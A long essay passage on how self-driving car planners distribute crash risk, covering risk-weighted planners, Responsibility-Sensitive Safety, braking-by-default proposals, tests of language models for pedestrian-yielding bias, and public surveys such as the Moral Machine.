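The planner calculates one risk for each vehicle, and the preprint has no term for the number of people inside. A full bus therefore counts as one road user in the sum, just like a cyclist or a car with only a driver.

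The error is partly hidden because people in heavy vehicles are safer. Suppose a 1,500 kg car with one occupant and a 3,500 kg minibus with ten crash head-on at a relative speed of 20 m/s. The minibus's velocity changes by 6 m/s and the car's by 14 m/s. On the invented injury curve used earlier, each person in the minibus has about a 3 percent chance of a serious injury, compared with 18 percent for the person in the car. The planner would therefore rate the minibus as the smaller risk, even though the expected number of serious injuries is higher there, at 0.29 compared with 0.18 in the car.

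The equality term would need care even if the car could count passengers. If the planner listed all ten people on the minibus separately, most of the gaps in risk it averaged would be between those passengers, whose risks are nearly identical. The average gap would then fall without anyone being treated more equally. Multiplying the minibus's risk by ten would also be wrong, because the planner would treat ten people with small risks as one road user with an enormous risk.

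### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the self-driving car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some scenarios are recordings of real traffic, and others are dangerous situations designed by hand. The principles had equal weights, except for the responsibility term, which the researchers switched off because the simulated traffic doesn't react to the car.

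In most scenarios, the risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The risk to the car was about the same with their planner as with the selfish one. The risk to people outside the car was lower, and the drop was especially clear for vulnerable road users. These road users still faced higher risks than others, because a collision hurts them more.

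The simulated accidents gave a less clear result. The selfish and ethical planners caused similar total harm to everyone outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch with the risk figures to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. If vulnerable road users did suffer less harm while the total stayed the same, people in other vehicles must have suffered more. That might be fair, since those people are better protected.

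The comparison shows the effect of including other people's risk in the planning, but it doesn't show that the equality term or the worst-injury term makes the result fairer, because the test didn't include a planner that only minimises total risk. Such a planner also takes account of the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, and it might have protected them just as well.

The risk estimates are also open to doubt. Tolksdorf and colleagues later used the same neural network to predict traffic in CommonRoad. They found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments of a prediction. They replaced those predictions with those of a simple model in which each road user keeps the same speed and rate of turn.

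### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the criticism was that some of the principles had been taken out of context and that they directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The criticism about context seems fair for the worst-injury term. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the term to Rawls, but his principles are meant for a whole society and have little relevance to the worst injury a single manoeuvre could cause, however unlikely.

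The principles also conflict. In the table above, C is best by average risk and B is best by average gap. This isn't necessarily a fault, since anyone who cares about both total harm and equality will face such conflicts. A weighted sum is one way to settle them, but the result depends on the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to a future social consensus.

Adding equality to a total-risk rule doesn't automatically prevent levelling down. The last section described a manoeuvre D that puts a risk of 6 on each of the four people. D is worse than B for three of them and no better for the occupant. With equal weights and an exponent of 20, D scores 6.0 and B scores 6.3, so the planner selects D unless D's worst possible injury is much more severe than B's. To avoid this, the weight on the average gap must be less than 0.9 times the weight on the average risk.

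### Egoistic, altruistic and collective cars

Tolksdorf and colleagues dropped the list of principles and tested a simpler change. For each pair of road users, their planner estimates the risk that the other one poses to the car and the risk that the car poses to the other one. They then compared three cost functions. The egoistic one averages the car's own risks from the $N$ other road users, the altruistic one averages the risks to those road users, and the collective one takes the mean of the two:

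$$J_e=\frac{w}{N}\sum_o R_{\text{car}\leftarrow o},\qquad J_a=\frac{w}{N}\sum_o R_{o\leftarrow\text{car}},\qquad J_c=\frac{J_e+J_a}{2}$$

The full formulas also add up the risks over each moment of the planned movement, and the researchers call these totals risk costs. If each collision were equally risky for both sides, the three functions would give the same score and the car would drive identically under all of them, so any difference in the results comes from differences between the two sides' risks.

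The test used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 with merging vehicles, and 65 based on recordings from the US 101 freeway. The researchers ran each scenario once with the egoistic function and three times with each of the others, once each assuming that other road users could predict the car well, moderately well or badly, for a total of 4,781 runs.

Compared with the egoistic function, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered every other road user's by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. These percentages have different bases, so we can't subtract one from the other. If the car and one other vehicle started with equal risk costs, an 8 percent rise and an 8.4 percent fall would almost cancel out, while a 22.3 percent fall would clearly lower the total. Over all the scenarios, total risk cost was no higher with the collective function than with the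 egoistic one.

The altruistic function did worst overall. It exposed the car to much more risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective function did. The table gives averages for the runs with moderate uncertainty. Distances to the nearest vehicle are measured centre to centre.

| | Egoistic | Collective | Altruistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-junction: distance travelled | 52.3 m | 51.8 m | 47.8 m |
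| T-junction: nearest vehicle | 4.10 m | 4.21 m | 3.84 m |
| Merging: distance travelled | 92.6 m | 93.8 m | 94.1 m |
| Merging: nearest vehicle | 9.31 m | 9.44 m | 9.40 m |
| Freeway: distance travelled | 109.0 m | 108.9 m | 107.8 m |
| Freeway: nearest vehicle | 5.60 m | 5.62 m | 5.46 m |

The car lost almost no progress when it counted other people's risk along with its own. With this collective function, it travelled 1 percent less far at the T-junction and slightly farther when merging. With the altruistic function, it travelled 9 percent less far at the T-junction and still ended up closer to other vehicles on average. One possible reason is that another driver can predict the car easily while the car cannot predict her well. Her estimated risk is then low and the car's is high, but the altruistic function ignores the car's risk, so it gives the car little incentive to keep away.

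The collective function was expected to do well on total risk cost, because that is what it minimises. It is more informative that the car's own safety fell only slightly. But this result depends on uncertainty levels that were set by hand, and it is based on the planner's own estimates of risk, not on injuries in simulated crashes.

Four fifths of the scenarios are also variants of one T-junction. Hölzer warns that a car that drives well in one environment may not do so in others. Tests on junctions, merges and freeways can't show how such a car would treat a pedestrian stepping off a kerb.

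The simulated traffic doesn't react to the car in either study. A real driver often brakes when somebody pulls out in front of her, so the simulations may make assertive driving look more dangerous than it is. They also can't show how people would respond to a considerate car over time. Geisslinger and colleagues worry that pedestrians will step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop. They included the responsibility term partly to discourage this, but the simulations can't show whether it would work.

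### Avoiding blame instead of weighing risk

Some engineers would rather the car not distribute harm at all. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Geisslinger and colleagues cite it as guaranteeing safety in the sense that the car is never responsible for an accident.

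The rules define safe distances. For example, a car following another must be able to stop in time even if the one in front brakes as hard as it can. The minimum gap is

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. During that time it may still be accelerating at up to $a$. It then brakes at no less than $b_r$, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to brake. Similar rules cover distances to the side, right of way and places with a poor view. The car must also avoid a crash that somebody else has caused, if it can do so without causing another.

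The parameters in this approach divide danger and delay between people, even though it never compares one person's life with another's. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the reaction time is half a second, $a$ is 2 m/s² and $b_f$ is 8 m/s². If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s² or more, it needs a gap of 26 metres. Raising that minimum to 6 m/s² cuts the gap to 15 metres. The shorter gap lets more traffic through but requires harder braking in an emergency, which is worse for standing passengers and anyone following closely.

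The rules must also assume a top speed for people the car can't see. If a child runs out from behind a parked van at 4 m/s but the designers assumed 2 m/s, the car may hit her without breaking any rule. Assuming a higher speed would protect her but slow everyone else down.

The rules also leave many choices open. In the lane example, if both positions between the truck and the cyclist leave a safe distance on each side, the rules allow either, and an ordinary cost function determines whether the cyclist or the occupant gets the extra 30 centimetres.

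### Braking by default

Hölzer reaches a similar position for emergencies. He proposes that a car facing a crash should brake, and that swerving should need a special justification. He is responding to a 2025 book by Paulo and Kirchmair, who argue that a car may change course to reduce harm, such as by swerving to save a larger group.

His main reason is that swerving adds uncertainty that braking in the lane avoids. A car that swerves has to predict how everyone in its new path will react, including people it hasn't detected. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Hölzer also argues that most dilemmas would arise because somebody broke the law, and he finds it ethically questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against the lives of those who caused the danger.

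He points to UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. The regulation allows evasive action only if it is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking, would not cause a collision with anybody in the car's predicted path, and would not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than is manageable.

The first condition can be read in two ways, which give different results in the three-manoeuvre example. If it concerns everyone's combined safety, leaving the road meets it, because the total risk falls from 14 to 12. If the manoeuvre must be at least as safe for the occupants considered separately, leaving the road fails, because their risk rises from 2 to 12. Under the second reading, the car may not accept any extra risk to its occupants to save somebody outside, however large the benefit. A regulator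 might adopt that reading without realising that it gives occupants priority.

Braking by default therefore also favours some people over others. It protects people in the next lane and on the pavement, as well as the occupants, who would otherwise risk a crash off the road, but it leaves those already in the car's path at greater risk. In a city, many of them will be pedestrians and cyclists, and some will have done nothing wrong. A cyclist who swerves around a pothole may not have broken any law, and a child who runs out is too young to be responsible, yet braking by default puts both in the same position as a reckless jaywalker.

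It would also suit a manufacturer, whose customers sit inside the car. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and says the views are his own. His argument about uncertainty doesn't depend on who benefits, and the example supports it. Leaving the road scores 12 and braking scores 14, where lower is better, so braking is the better choice if the planner has underestimated the danger of the ditch by more than a sixth.

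The argument is much weaker when the difference is large. If braking would leave the cyclist with a risk of 100 and the ditch still had a risk of 12, the estimate for the ditch would have to be too low by a factor of more than eight for braking to be safer. A better default would be to brake unless the expected benefit of swerving exceeds the likely error in the estimates by a clear margin. Hölzer's position is compatible with this, because he recommends braking by default only until cars can manage the uncertainties adequately. The size of the margin would be another choice about who bears the risk, and regulators could raise or lower it as the cars' predictions improved.

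### What cars might learn from drivers

In all these proposals, someone specifies what the car should minimise or which rules it must follow. A planner that instead learns from recordings of human driving may also learn the drivers' biases. Suppose the recorded drivers stopped for 80 percent of pedestrians in one group and 60 percent in another. A planner that imitates them accurately will reproduce both rates if it can tell the groups apart. On average, 0.25 cars would pass a pedestrian in the first group before one stopped, compared with 0.67 in the second.

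*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited about 30 percent longer than white pedestrians for a human driver to let them cross. Longer waits can be dangerous because impatient people take more risks. *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025), from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a project that uses video and virtual reality to study how pedestrians' appearance affects drivers and how self-driving cars might copy the pattern.

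Yoldas and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models, whose common sense some researchers want to use for driving decisions. They described in words 3,157 street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a personal characteristic, such as the pedestrian's sex, religion or disability, left everything else unchanged, and asked the models whether the car should stop.

Three of the four language models nearly always stopped. Where GPT-4o's differences between groups were significant, they were around half a percentage point. Llama-3.1 stopped in at least 99.6 percent of cases for every disability except paralysis, for which it stopped in 95 percent. Qwen-3 was much less consistent. It stopped in 92 percent of cases when the pedestrian's sex was unspecified, 61 percent when the pedestrian was described as female, and only 10 percent when the pedestrian was described as paralysed.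 The paralysis result may reflect an assumption that a paralysed person wouldn't step into the road, but that can't explain the result for women.

A second test used models that can interpret images. The researchers selected images for which the model had answered that the pedestrian wanted to cross and could do so safely only if the car stopped. They then asked it separately whether the car should stop. The most cautious model typically answered yes in about 30 percent of these cases, and the least cautious in 1 percent. The answers also varied with the sex, ethnicity and other characteristics that the models attributed to the pedestrian. But two images can differ in many other ways, so this test is weaker evidence of bias than the first. The models' failure to recommend stopping when their own earlier answers called for it is a more basic problem, and it affects every pedestrian.

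Yoldas and colleagues tested GPT-4o and some smaller models that a car might be able to run on board. None had special training for the task. The researchers didn't test a car or a planner that had learned from recorded driving, although AutoSpies' headline, *UK Study Claims Autonomous Vehicles Consider Race, Age, Disabilities And Gender*, makes the results sound like a finding about cars on the road. The study is a good reason to test a planner for bias before using it, but it doesn't show that robotaxis stop less often for women or disabled people.

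How likely a planner is to copy drivers' bias depends on what information it receives. A planner that receives only positions and speeds has no data on skin colour. If the two groups in the earlier example were equally common, it would learn to stop for 70 percent of people in both groups. Location could still indicate which group a person belongs to, since a planner with street data might learn that drivers rarely stop in a certain neighbourhood. A network that goes directly from camera images to steering and braking receives much more information that could distinguish the groups.

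A planner that learns from people could also pick up good habits. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite evidence that human drivers accept some risk themselves to protect others. Engineers can check for bad habits by showing the finished planner the same simulated crossing many times and changing only the pedestrian. Hölzer notes that unequal treatment may stay hidden unless developers evaluate the results separately for different groups. At marked crossings, a simpler remedy is a fixed rule that the car stops for anyone waiting to cross, whatever its planner has learned.

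## What do people prefer, and should their preferences decide?

A planner that learns from recorded driving copies what people do on the road. Researchers have also asked people what a self-driving car should do, and some have proposed writing the answers into its software. But the answers often depend on how the question is asked, which makes this proposal harder to justify.

### Approving of a car and buying it

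*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (*Science*, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans conducted in 2015. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each.

| Participants | What they judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 182 | Killing one passenger to spare ten pedestrians | 76% thought this more moral than killing the ten |
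| 451 | The same sacrifice to spare between one and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 259 | Buying a car, while imagining a family member in it | Median likelihood of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
| 267 | Dividing 100 points among algorithms | The self-sacrificing one got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
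| 376 | Making the sacrifice a legal duty | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 393 | Buying a car with and without such a law | Median likelihood of 21 with the law, 59 without |

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan describe a social dilemma in which people want others to buy cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in cars that protect their passengers. The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone, but participants disliked that idea. If such a law led people to keep driving themselves, the delay in adopting self-driving cars could cause more deaths than the law prevented.

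The surveys probably exaggerate this danger. The purchase questions described a crash in which the car would kill the buyer, but a real buyer faces only a tiny chance of such a crash. The questions also didn't compare the risks of an equal-weight car with those of driving, a comparison Berkey thinks companies could give buyers. Participants weren't eager to buy even the protective car, so some of their reluctance was about self-driving cars in general. The researchers caution that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a new public issue and may not last.

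A later paper, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), also supports the preference for saving more people, based on choices people made while driving a virtual car. But in *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car* (2020), Tripat Gill found that people thought it more acceptable to harm a pedestrian to protect themselves when a self-driving car made the decision than when they were driving, and that they put the responsibility on the car. The difference was smaller when the victim was a child or when there were five pedestrians. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from surveys like these, which might not fully reflect the real situation.

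### Choosing a position in the lane

The conflict between approving and buying may be milder when people choose between small risks. Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl tested this in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), an experiment that Haiden (2024) summarises in *The ethics of autonomous driving*. They asked German respondents where a self-driving car should drive between two other vehicles, and told them that a collision was unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The probability of a collision depended only on the distance between the vehicles, so the middle position led to the fewest collisions.

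Respondents chose the middle when both vehicles carried the same number of people. Otherwise they moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, even when they imagined themselves as the passenger. A follow-up study found that most people knew the middle had the lowest total risk of a collision. They were accepting some extra danger to themselves so that fewer people would die.

Here are invented figures for a car passing between a cyclist and a car with four people in it.

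| Expected deaths per million passes | Middle | Closer to the cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-driving car's occupant | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Four people in the other car, together | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Cyclist | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The occupant sacrifices little by being generous, since her risk rises by only 5 percent, while the cyclist's risk rises by half. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people care about numbers than that they would make large sacrifices themselves.

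It also doesn't show that people want cars to drive closer to cyclists. Krügel and Uhl assumed that every collision kills everyone, which removed the main difference between a cyclist and someone in a car. In real traffic, a sideways collision that kills a cyclist may leave four people in a car unhurt. People with the same concern for reducing deaths would then want the self-driving car to move away from the cyclist.

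### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also had the idea for the Moral Machine, a website that their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. By 2018, when the team published its results, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made about 40 million decisions on it.

Visitors judged crashes in sets of 13. In each crash the car could stay on course or swerve, and each option killed a different group. One crash was completely random. The other 12 tested six characteristics, with two crashes for each: age, sex, fitness, social status, the number of victims, and whether they were humans or pets. The crashes also varied in whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving a group required the car to swerve. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each factor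 changed a group's chance of being spared.

People most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and young people over old. They also favoured pedestrians who crossed legally and people of high status. They had weak preferences for fit people over less fit people, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving.

Young people's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than old people's, so users spared the young about three times in four. The figures would be the same if 49 percent of users always spared the young and the other 51 percent ignored age. The average preference can therefore be strong even if most users think age shouldn't count.

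The researchers sorted countries into three clusters by their answers. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes many countries in the Far East, and the Southern one includes Latin America and countries with French influence. People in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for sparing the young than people in the Eastern one, who cared more about whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. Southern countries had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed* reports that 491,921 users gave details about themselves, and that the researchers found marked differences between clusters but not between demographic groups.

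Hölzer asks whether respecting such differences would require a different version of the car for each country. The data are a poor basis for that, because they come from whoever chose to visit the website. Users were disproportionately young, male and college-educated, and too few people in Africa took part to form a cluster there. Collecting 40 million decisions makes random error tiny but doesn't correct this bias in who took part.

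### When people can choose equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that a victim's sex or status should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this limit had shaped the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions, such as whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. About half the participants had to pick one of the two options. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

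The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results. For example, 87.7 percent of people chose to save women rather than men. But 97.9 percent preferred equal treatment when it was available. Support for sparing people of high status fell from 79.7 percent to 12.7 percent, a comparison Hölzer takes from Paulo and Kirchmair's 2025 book.

Bigman and Gray compare the Moral Machine with an imagined survey that makes people choose between killing a Black person and a white person. The combined answers could reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want to share the road with cars programmed with that bias.

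People might have chosen "treat equally" because it sounds kinder than the other answers, which mention killing. So the researchers reworded that answer for a survey of 843 Americans to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent preferred to spare law-abiding people. In another survey of 993 Americans, 89.9 percent would rather allow on the road a car that considered only the situation, such as the number of people, than one that also considered who those people were.

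In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), from the Moral Machine team, pointed out that equal treatment could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had already changed the wording, and on half the questions support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with the new version. The wording may not explain the whole fall, because the participants were different too. The original survey used samples chosen to resemble the two countries' populations, while the later one recruited people through Mechanical Turk.

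The team also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After judging their 13 crashes, users could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment in the middle. More than half a million people did so. The most common setting was equal treatment for sex, fitness, staying on course, and passengers against pedestrians, but not for age, number of lives, legal crossing, or humans against pets. The only clear reversal was on status, where users had favoured high-status people in the crashes but chose equal treatment on the slider.

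Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on their earlier choices, and this starting position may have influenced where they left it. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, but only about a third of users moved the least-used one, so the starting position could have mattered a good deal for some factors.

The two groups of researchers therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Neither finds that people want cars to consider sex, fitness or status when they have the option of ignoring these traits. According to Hölzer, Bonnefon has said that the team included status partly to show the limits of using such experiments to set policy. The groups disagree mainly about age. In Bigman and Gray's original survey, about 80 percent of people chose to treat children and elderly people equally, but Hölzer gives their figure for ignoring age as 61.1 percent, and the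 slider responses favour the young. Because the results vary with how the question is asked, a legislature that wanted to follow public opinion on age would first have to decide which survey to use.

### Do people want to save more lives?

Paulo and Kirchmair consider the preference for saving the larger group perhaps the most important finding in their book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. They cite Bigman and Gray's data as showing that 81.6 percent of people still wanted to save more lives when equal treatment was an option, while 17.9 percent chose equal treatment. Hölzer disputes this because he reads the supplement to Bigman and Gray's letter as giving the figures the other way round for the survey with the new wording. If he is right, this would undermine much of Paulo and Kirchmair's case.

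Paulo and Kirchmair are almost certainly right. Neither figure appears in the letter's main text, but the rest of the published exchange is hard to reconcile with Hölzer's reading. Awad and colleagues note that equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving many or few. Bigman and Gray write that the survey with the new wording differed substantially from the original only on lawfulness. If 81.6 percent had wanted the car to ignore numbers, that would have been a far bigger difference. The new wording also generally made equal treatment less popular. Bigman and Gray's data are public, so counting the original answers could remove the remaining doubt.

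Even if Hölzer were right, other evidence, including the surveys by Bonnefon and his colleagues and the lane experiment, would still suggest that people prefer to save more lives. But this preference has limits. Paulo and Kirchmair cite a study in which about 90 percent of people thought it permissible to divert a runaway tram towards one person to save five, while only about 10 percent would allow someone to push a man off a footbridge to stop the tram.

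Paulo and Kirchmair imagine a similar case with cars. An empty self-driving car's brakes fail and it heads for five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a microcar carrying one passenger into its path. They think this would be wrong, although they would let a car swerve towards one person to avoid five. A planner that only added up deaths would sacrifice the microcar's passenger, so a survey result like 81.6 percent doesn't show that people want the total-risk rule in every case.

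### Do experts disagree with the public?

For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on self-driving cars. In one imagined case, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either hit the boulder and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then tested each expert's answer by changing the details, for instance by adding people or making one of them pregnant.

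Thirteen experts kept their opinion in both cases, eight changed it in one, and eight changed it in both. Eleven wavered without committing, and six avoided the question. One of those six suggested tossing a coin, but added that the technology should stop if cars would need to do so more than very rarely.

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives, and ten stressed obeying the rules of the road. Some had practical reasons for steering towards one person instead of a group, since a group's movements are harder to predict and aiming away from it may be safer. Another expert rejected saving the larger number, comparing it to killing a healthy person for her organs, as in the survival lottery. One first considered which choice would be better for the company's public relations, then decided that killing anyone would look bad.

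These counts of reasons raised in conversation don't measure how common each view is among engineers. The researchers recruited some participants through others, and nearly all worked in Western countries. Still, the interviews give little support to the idea that leaving the choice to experts would avoid moral disagreement. Experts know more than the public about braking distances and prediction errors, but their moral reasons are much the same as other people's.

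### Why ask the public?

Regulators have good reason to find out what people prefer, because people may reject cars whose behaviour appals them. Jana Schaich Borg, a neuroscientist at Duke University, told Inside Science that self-driving cars can save lives only if society trusts them, and that it won't if the cars act against people's moral values. Awad and colleagues similarly want to anticipate the kinds of deaths that would offend the public and derail the industry. This doesn't show that regulators should do what people prefer, since they could also explain a better rule or introduce it gradually.

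Another reason is that people who use the roads bear the risks, so they should have a say in how cars distribute them. But then surveys should ask about the everyday shifts in risk that Shariff described to Inside Science, and most ask about rare dilemmas. Hölzer also points out that current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or status, and sometimes can't count the people in front of them. He wants policymakers to rely on studies whose scenarios match what cars can do.

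### Turning votes into a decision

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including several members of the Moral Machine team, showed how a machine could use such answers directly. Their system starts with each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes. The voters were 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.

The system then builds a model of each voter, because nobody can vote in advance on every possible crash. It describes an outcome $x$ by a list of features, such as the number of children spared and whether they were crossing legally. For voter $v$, it estimates the feature weights $\beta_v$ that best explain her choices. Her score for an outcome is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight ($\beta_v\cdot x$), plus a random term because people don't always answer consistently.

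Keeping over a million separate models in a car would be impractical, so the system averages the weights of all $N$ voters:

$$\bar\beta=\frac1N\sum_{v=1}^{N}\beta_v$$

In an emergency, the software lists the possible outcomes and selects the one with the highest average score, $\bar\beta\cdot x$. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this calculation can replace an election. Under their model, if outcome $a$ has a higher average score than $b$, any ranking with $a$ above $b$ is more common among voters than the same ranking with the two swapped. Several standard voting rules will therefore choose the outcome with the highest average score, so the car doesn't have to simulate a million ballots.

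Adapting the three-manoeuvre example shows how averaging preferences affects a minority. Suppose only A (brake in lane) and C (leave the road) are available, and ten voters each give a weight to the occupant's risk and the cyclist's. Nine commuters give the occupant 1.5 and the cyclist 1. The tenth voter, who cycles everywhere, gives both a weight of 1. The average weights are 1.45 and 1, so A scores 14.9 and C scores 17.4. These scores measure harm, so the lower one wins and the car brakes in its lane. The tenth voter loses every encounter of this kind, not just one vote. Unlike a party that loses an election, she can't hope to win the next time, because she can't expect commuters to become a minority.

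Averaging can also produce the opposite problem, where one voter overrules nine. If the tenth voter gives the cyclist a weight of 5, the average weights become 1.45 and 1.4. A then scores 19.7, while C still scores 17.4. In the model of Noothigattu and colleagues, people who choose more consistently get larger weights, so they have more influence than people who see both sides. That doesn't protect minorities, because people with a firm prejudice gain the same advantage.

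### Harris's attack

John Harris, the philosopher who imagined the survival lottery, rejects this approach in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). As he understands the argument behind the Moral Machine, researchers find out what the public would prefer, then use the results to claim popular support and to assure buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. They treat the public's agreement as a moral licence, and that licence as permission to program cars to kill some people to save others. Harris thinks every step of this argument fails. He also accuses the researchers of making reckless assumptions about what the cars can do and about the nature of morality and law.

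He is right that public agreement isn't enough to justify a rule. If a million people vote that cars should put cyclists at greater risk, the cyclists haven't consented, and the vote gives them no reason to think the rule fair. His criticism is less fair to Awad and colleagues, who say in their reply only that policymakers would benefit from knowing what citizens prefer. It applies much better to the voting-based system, which turns preferences directly into a decision about who gets hurt.

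Harris's objection also doesn't rule out every public vote. Some questions have several acceptable answers, and someone has to pick one. A town might reasonably have cars pass its parked vans at 15 mph or at 18 mph, depending on how its residents value safety and time. A vote is a fair way to choose between those speeds if both keep everyone's risk below an acceptable limit, but it isn't a fair way to decide whether children's interests should count.

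### Testing preferences against moral theory

Paulo and Kirchmair try to give public opinion a role without letting it decide alone. Part of their book is a dialogue between two professors: Principia, who distrusts surveys of moral opinion, and Skeptico, who thinks the preferences they reveal have some value. Paulo and Kirchmair favour a method from Savulescu and colleagues called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which compares public preferences with established moral theories. The better a policy fits both, the stronger the case for it.

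Before the comparison, researchers have to "launder" the preferences by removing the effects of bias and poor survey design, for example by allowing people to choose equal treatment. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker for unclear cases.

Paulo and Kirchmair illustrate this with age. The Moral Machine found a strong preference for saving the young, but most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys preferred equal treatment. Moral theories also conflict, since a utilitarian would favour the young and a Kantian would not. Because human rights include a right to equality and most jurisdictions ban age discrimination, Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age. They think cars should also ignore sex and status but save the greater number, as part of an overall aim of reducing risk.

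Hölzer finds the approach promising but objects that it mostly leaves open how to do the balancing. In Rawls's original idea of reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Paulo and Kirchmair's version risks only adding up support from each side. Hölzer also doubts that human rights are an independent third test, because the moral theories may already include the same ban on discrimination.

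Philosophers also revise their moral theories, so those theories aren't a fixed standard for testing opinions. Thomson once defended diverting the tram but later rejected that view. A survey showing that 90 percent of people disagree with her would be a reason to re-examine her arguments, but it wouldn't refute them.

Human rights would protect minorities better as a limit than as a tie-breaker, which applies only when the other two tests are unclear. If most voters and several moral theories supported a rule that harmed a small group, the method would approve it without considering human rights. Hölzer describes human rights as a gatekeeper, which would solve this problem if they could exclude a policy before anyone counted its support. Even then, a ban on discrimination might not help cyclists, because discrimination laws usually list characteristics such as age, sex and race, not how someone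 travels. Cyclists would need more specific protection, such as a maximum risk for each person or a check on each group's annual injuries.

Occupant priority is also a difficult case for the method because it is unclear which answer counts as the public's preference. In surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 76 percent of people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet when they imagined being that passenger, their average support for government rules requiring the sacrifice was between 36 and 48 out of 100, and they were much less willing to buy a car under such rules. Laundering can remove a misleading question, but all three questions here are clear. People answered differently as moral judges, citizens and buyers, so anyone who uses the method must first decide which role's answers to count.

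## Should the owner, the manufacturer or the law set the criterion?

Even if the public agreed on a standard, somebody would still have to turn it into weights in a cost function. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) contrasts a personal setting that each user controls with a mandatory one that is the same in every car. Today's cars mostly follow a third arrangement, in which the manufacturer's engineers choose the weights within whatever limits the law sets.

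### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a knob with three settings. On the altruistic setting, the car sacrifices its passengers to save people outside, and on the egoistic setting it does the reverse. On the impartial setting, everyone counts equally and the car takes the option with the fewest deaths. A parent could turn the knob towards egoism when her child gets in and turn it back after dropping him off.

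Their main argument is legal. Suppose a car must either hit several pedestrians or crash and kill the one person inside. A human driver who stays on course can plead necessity because she is saving her own life. A programmer who writes the same choice into the software is in no danger, and Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would excuse him for choosing several deaths over one. If the passenger sets the knob herself, her own life is at stake, so the defence may apply. She would then avoid punishment but might still owe compensation.

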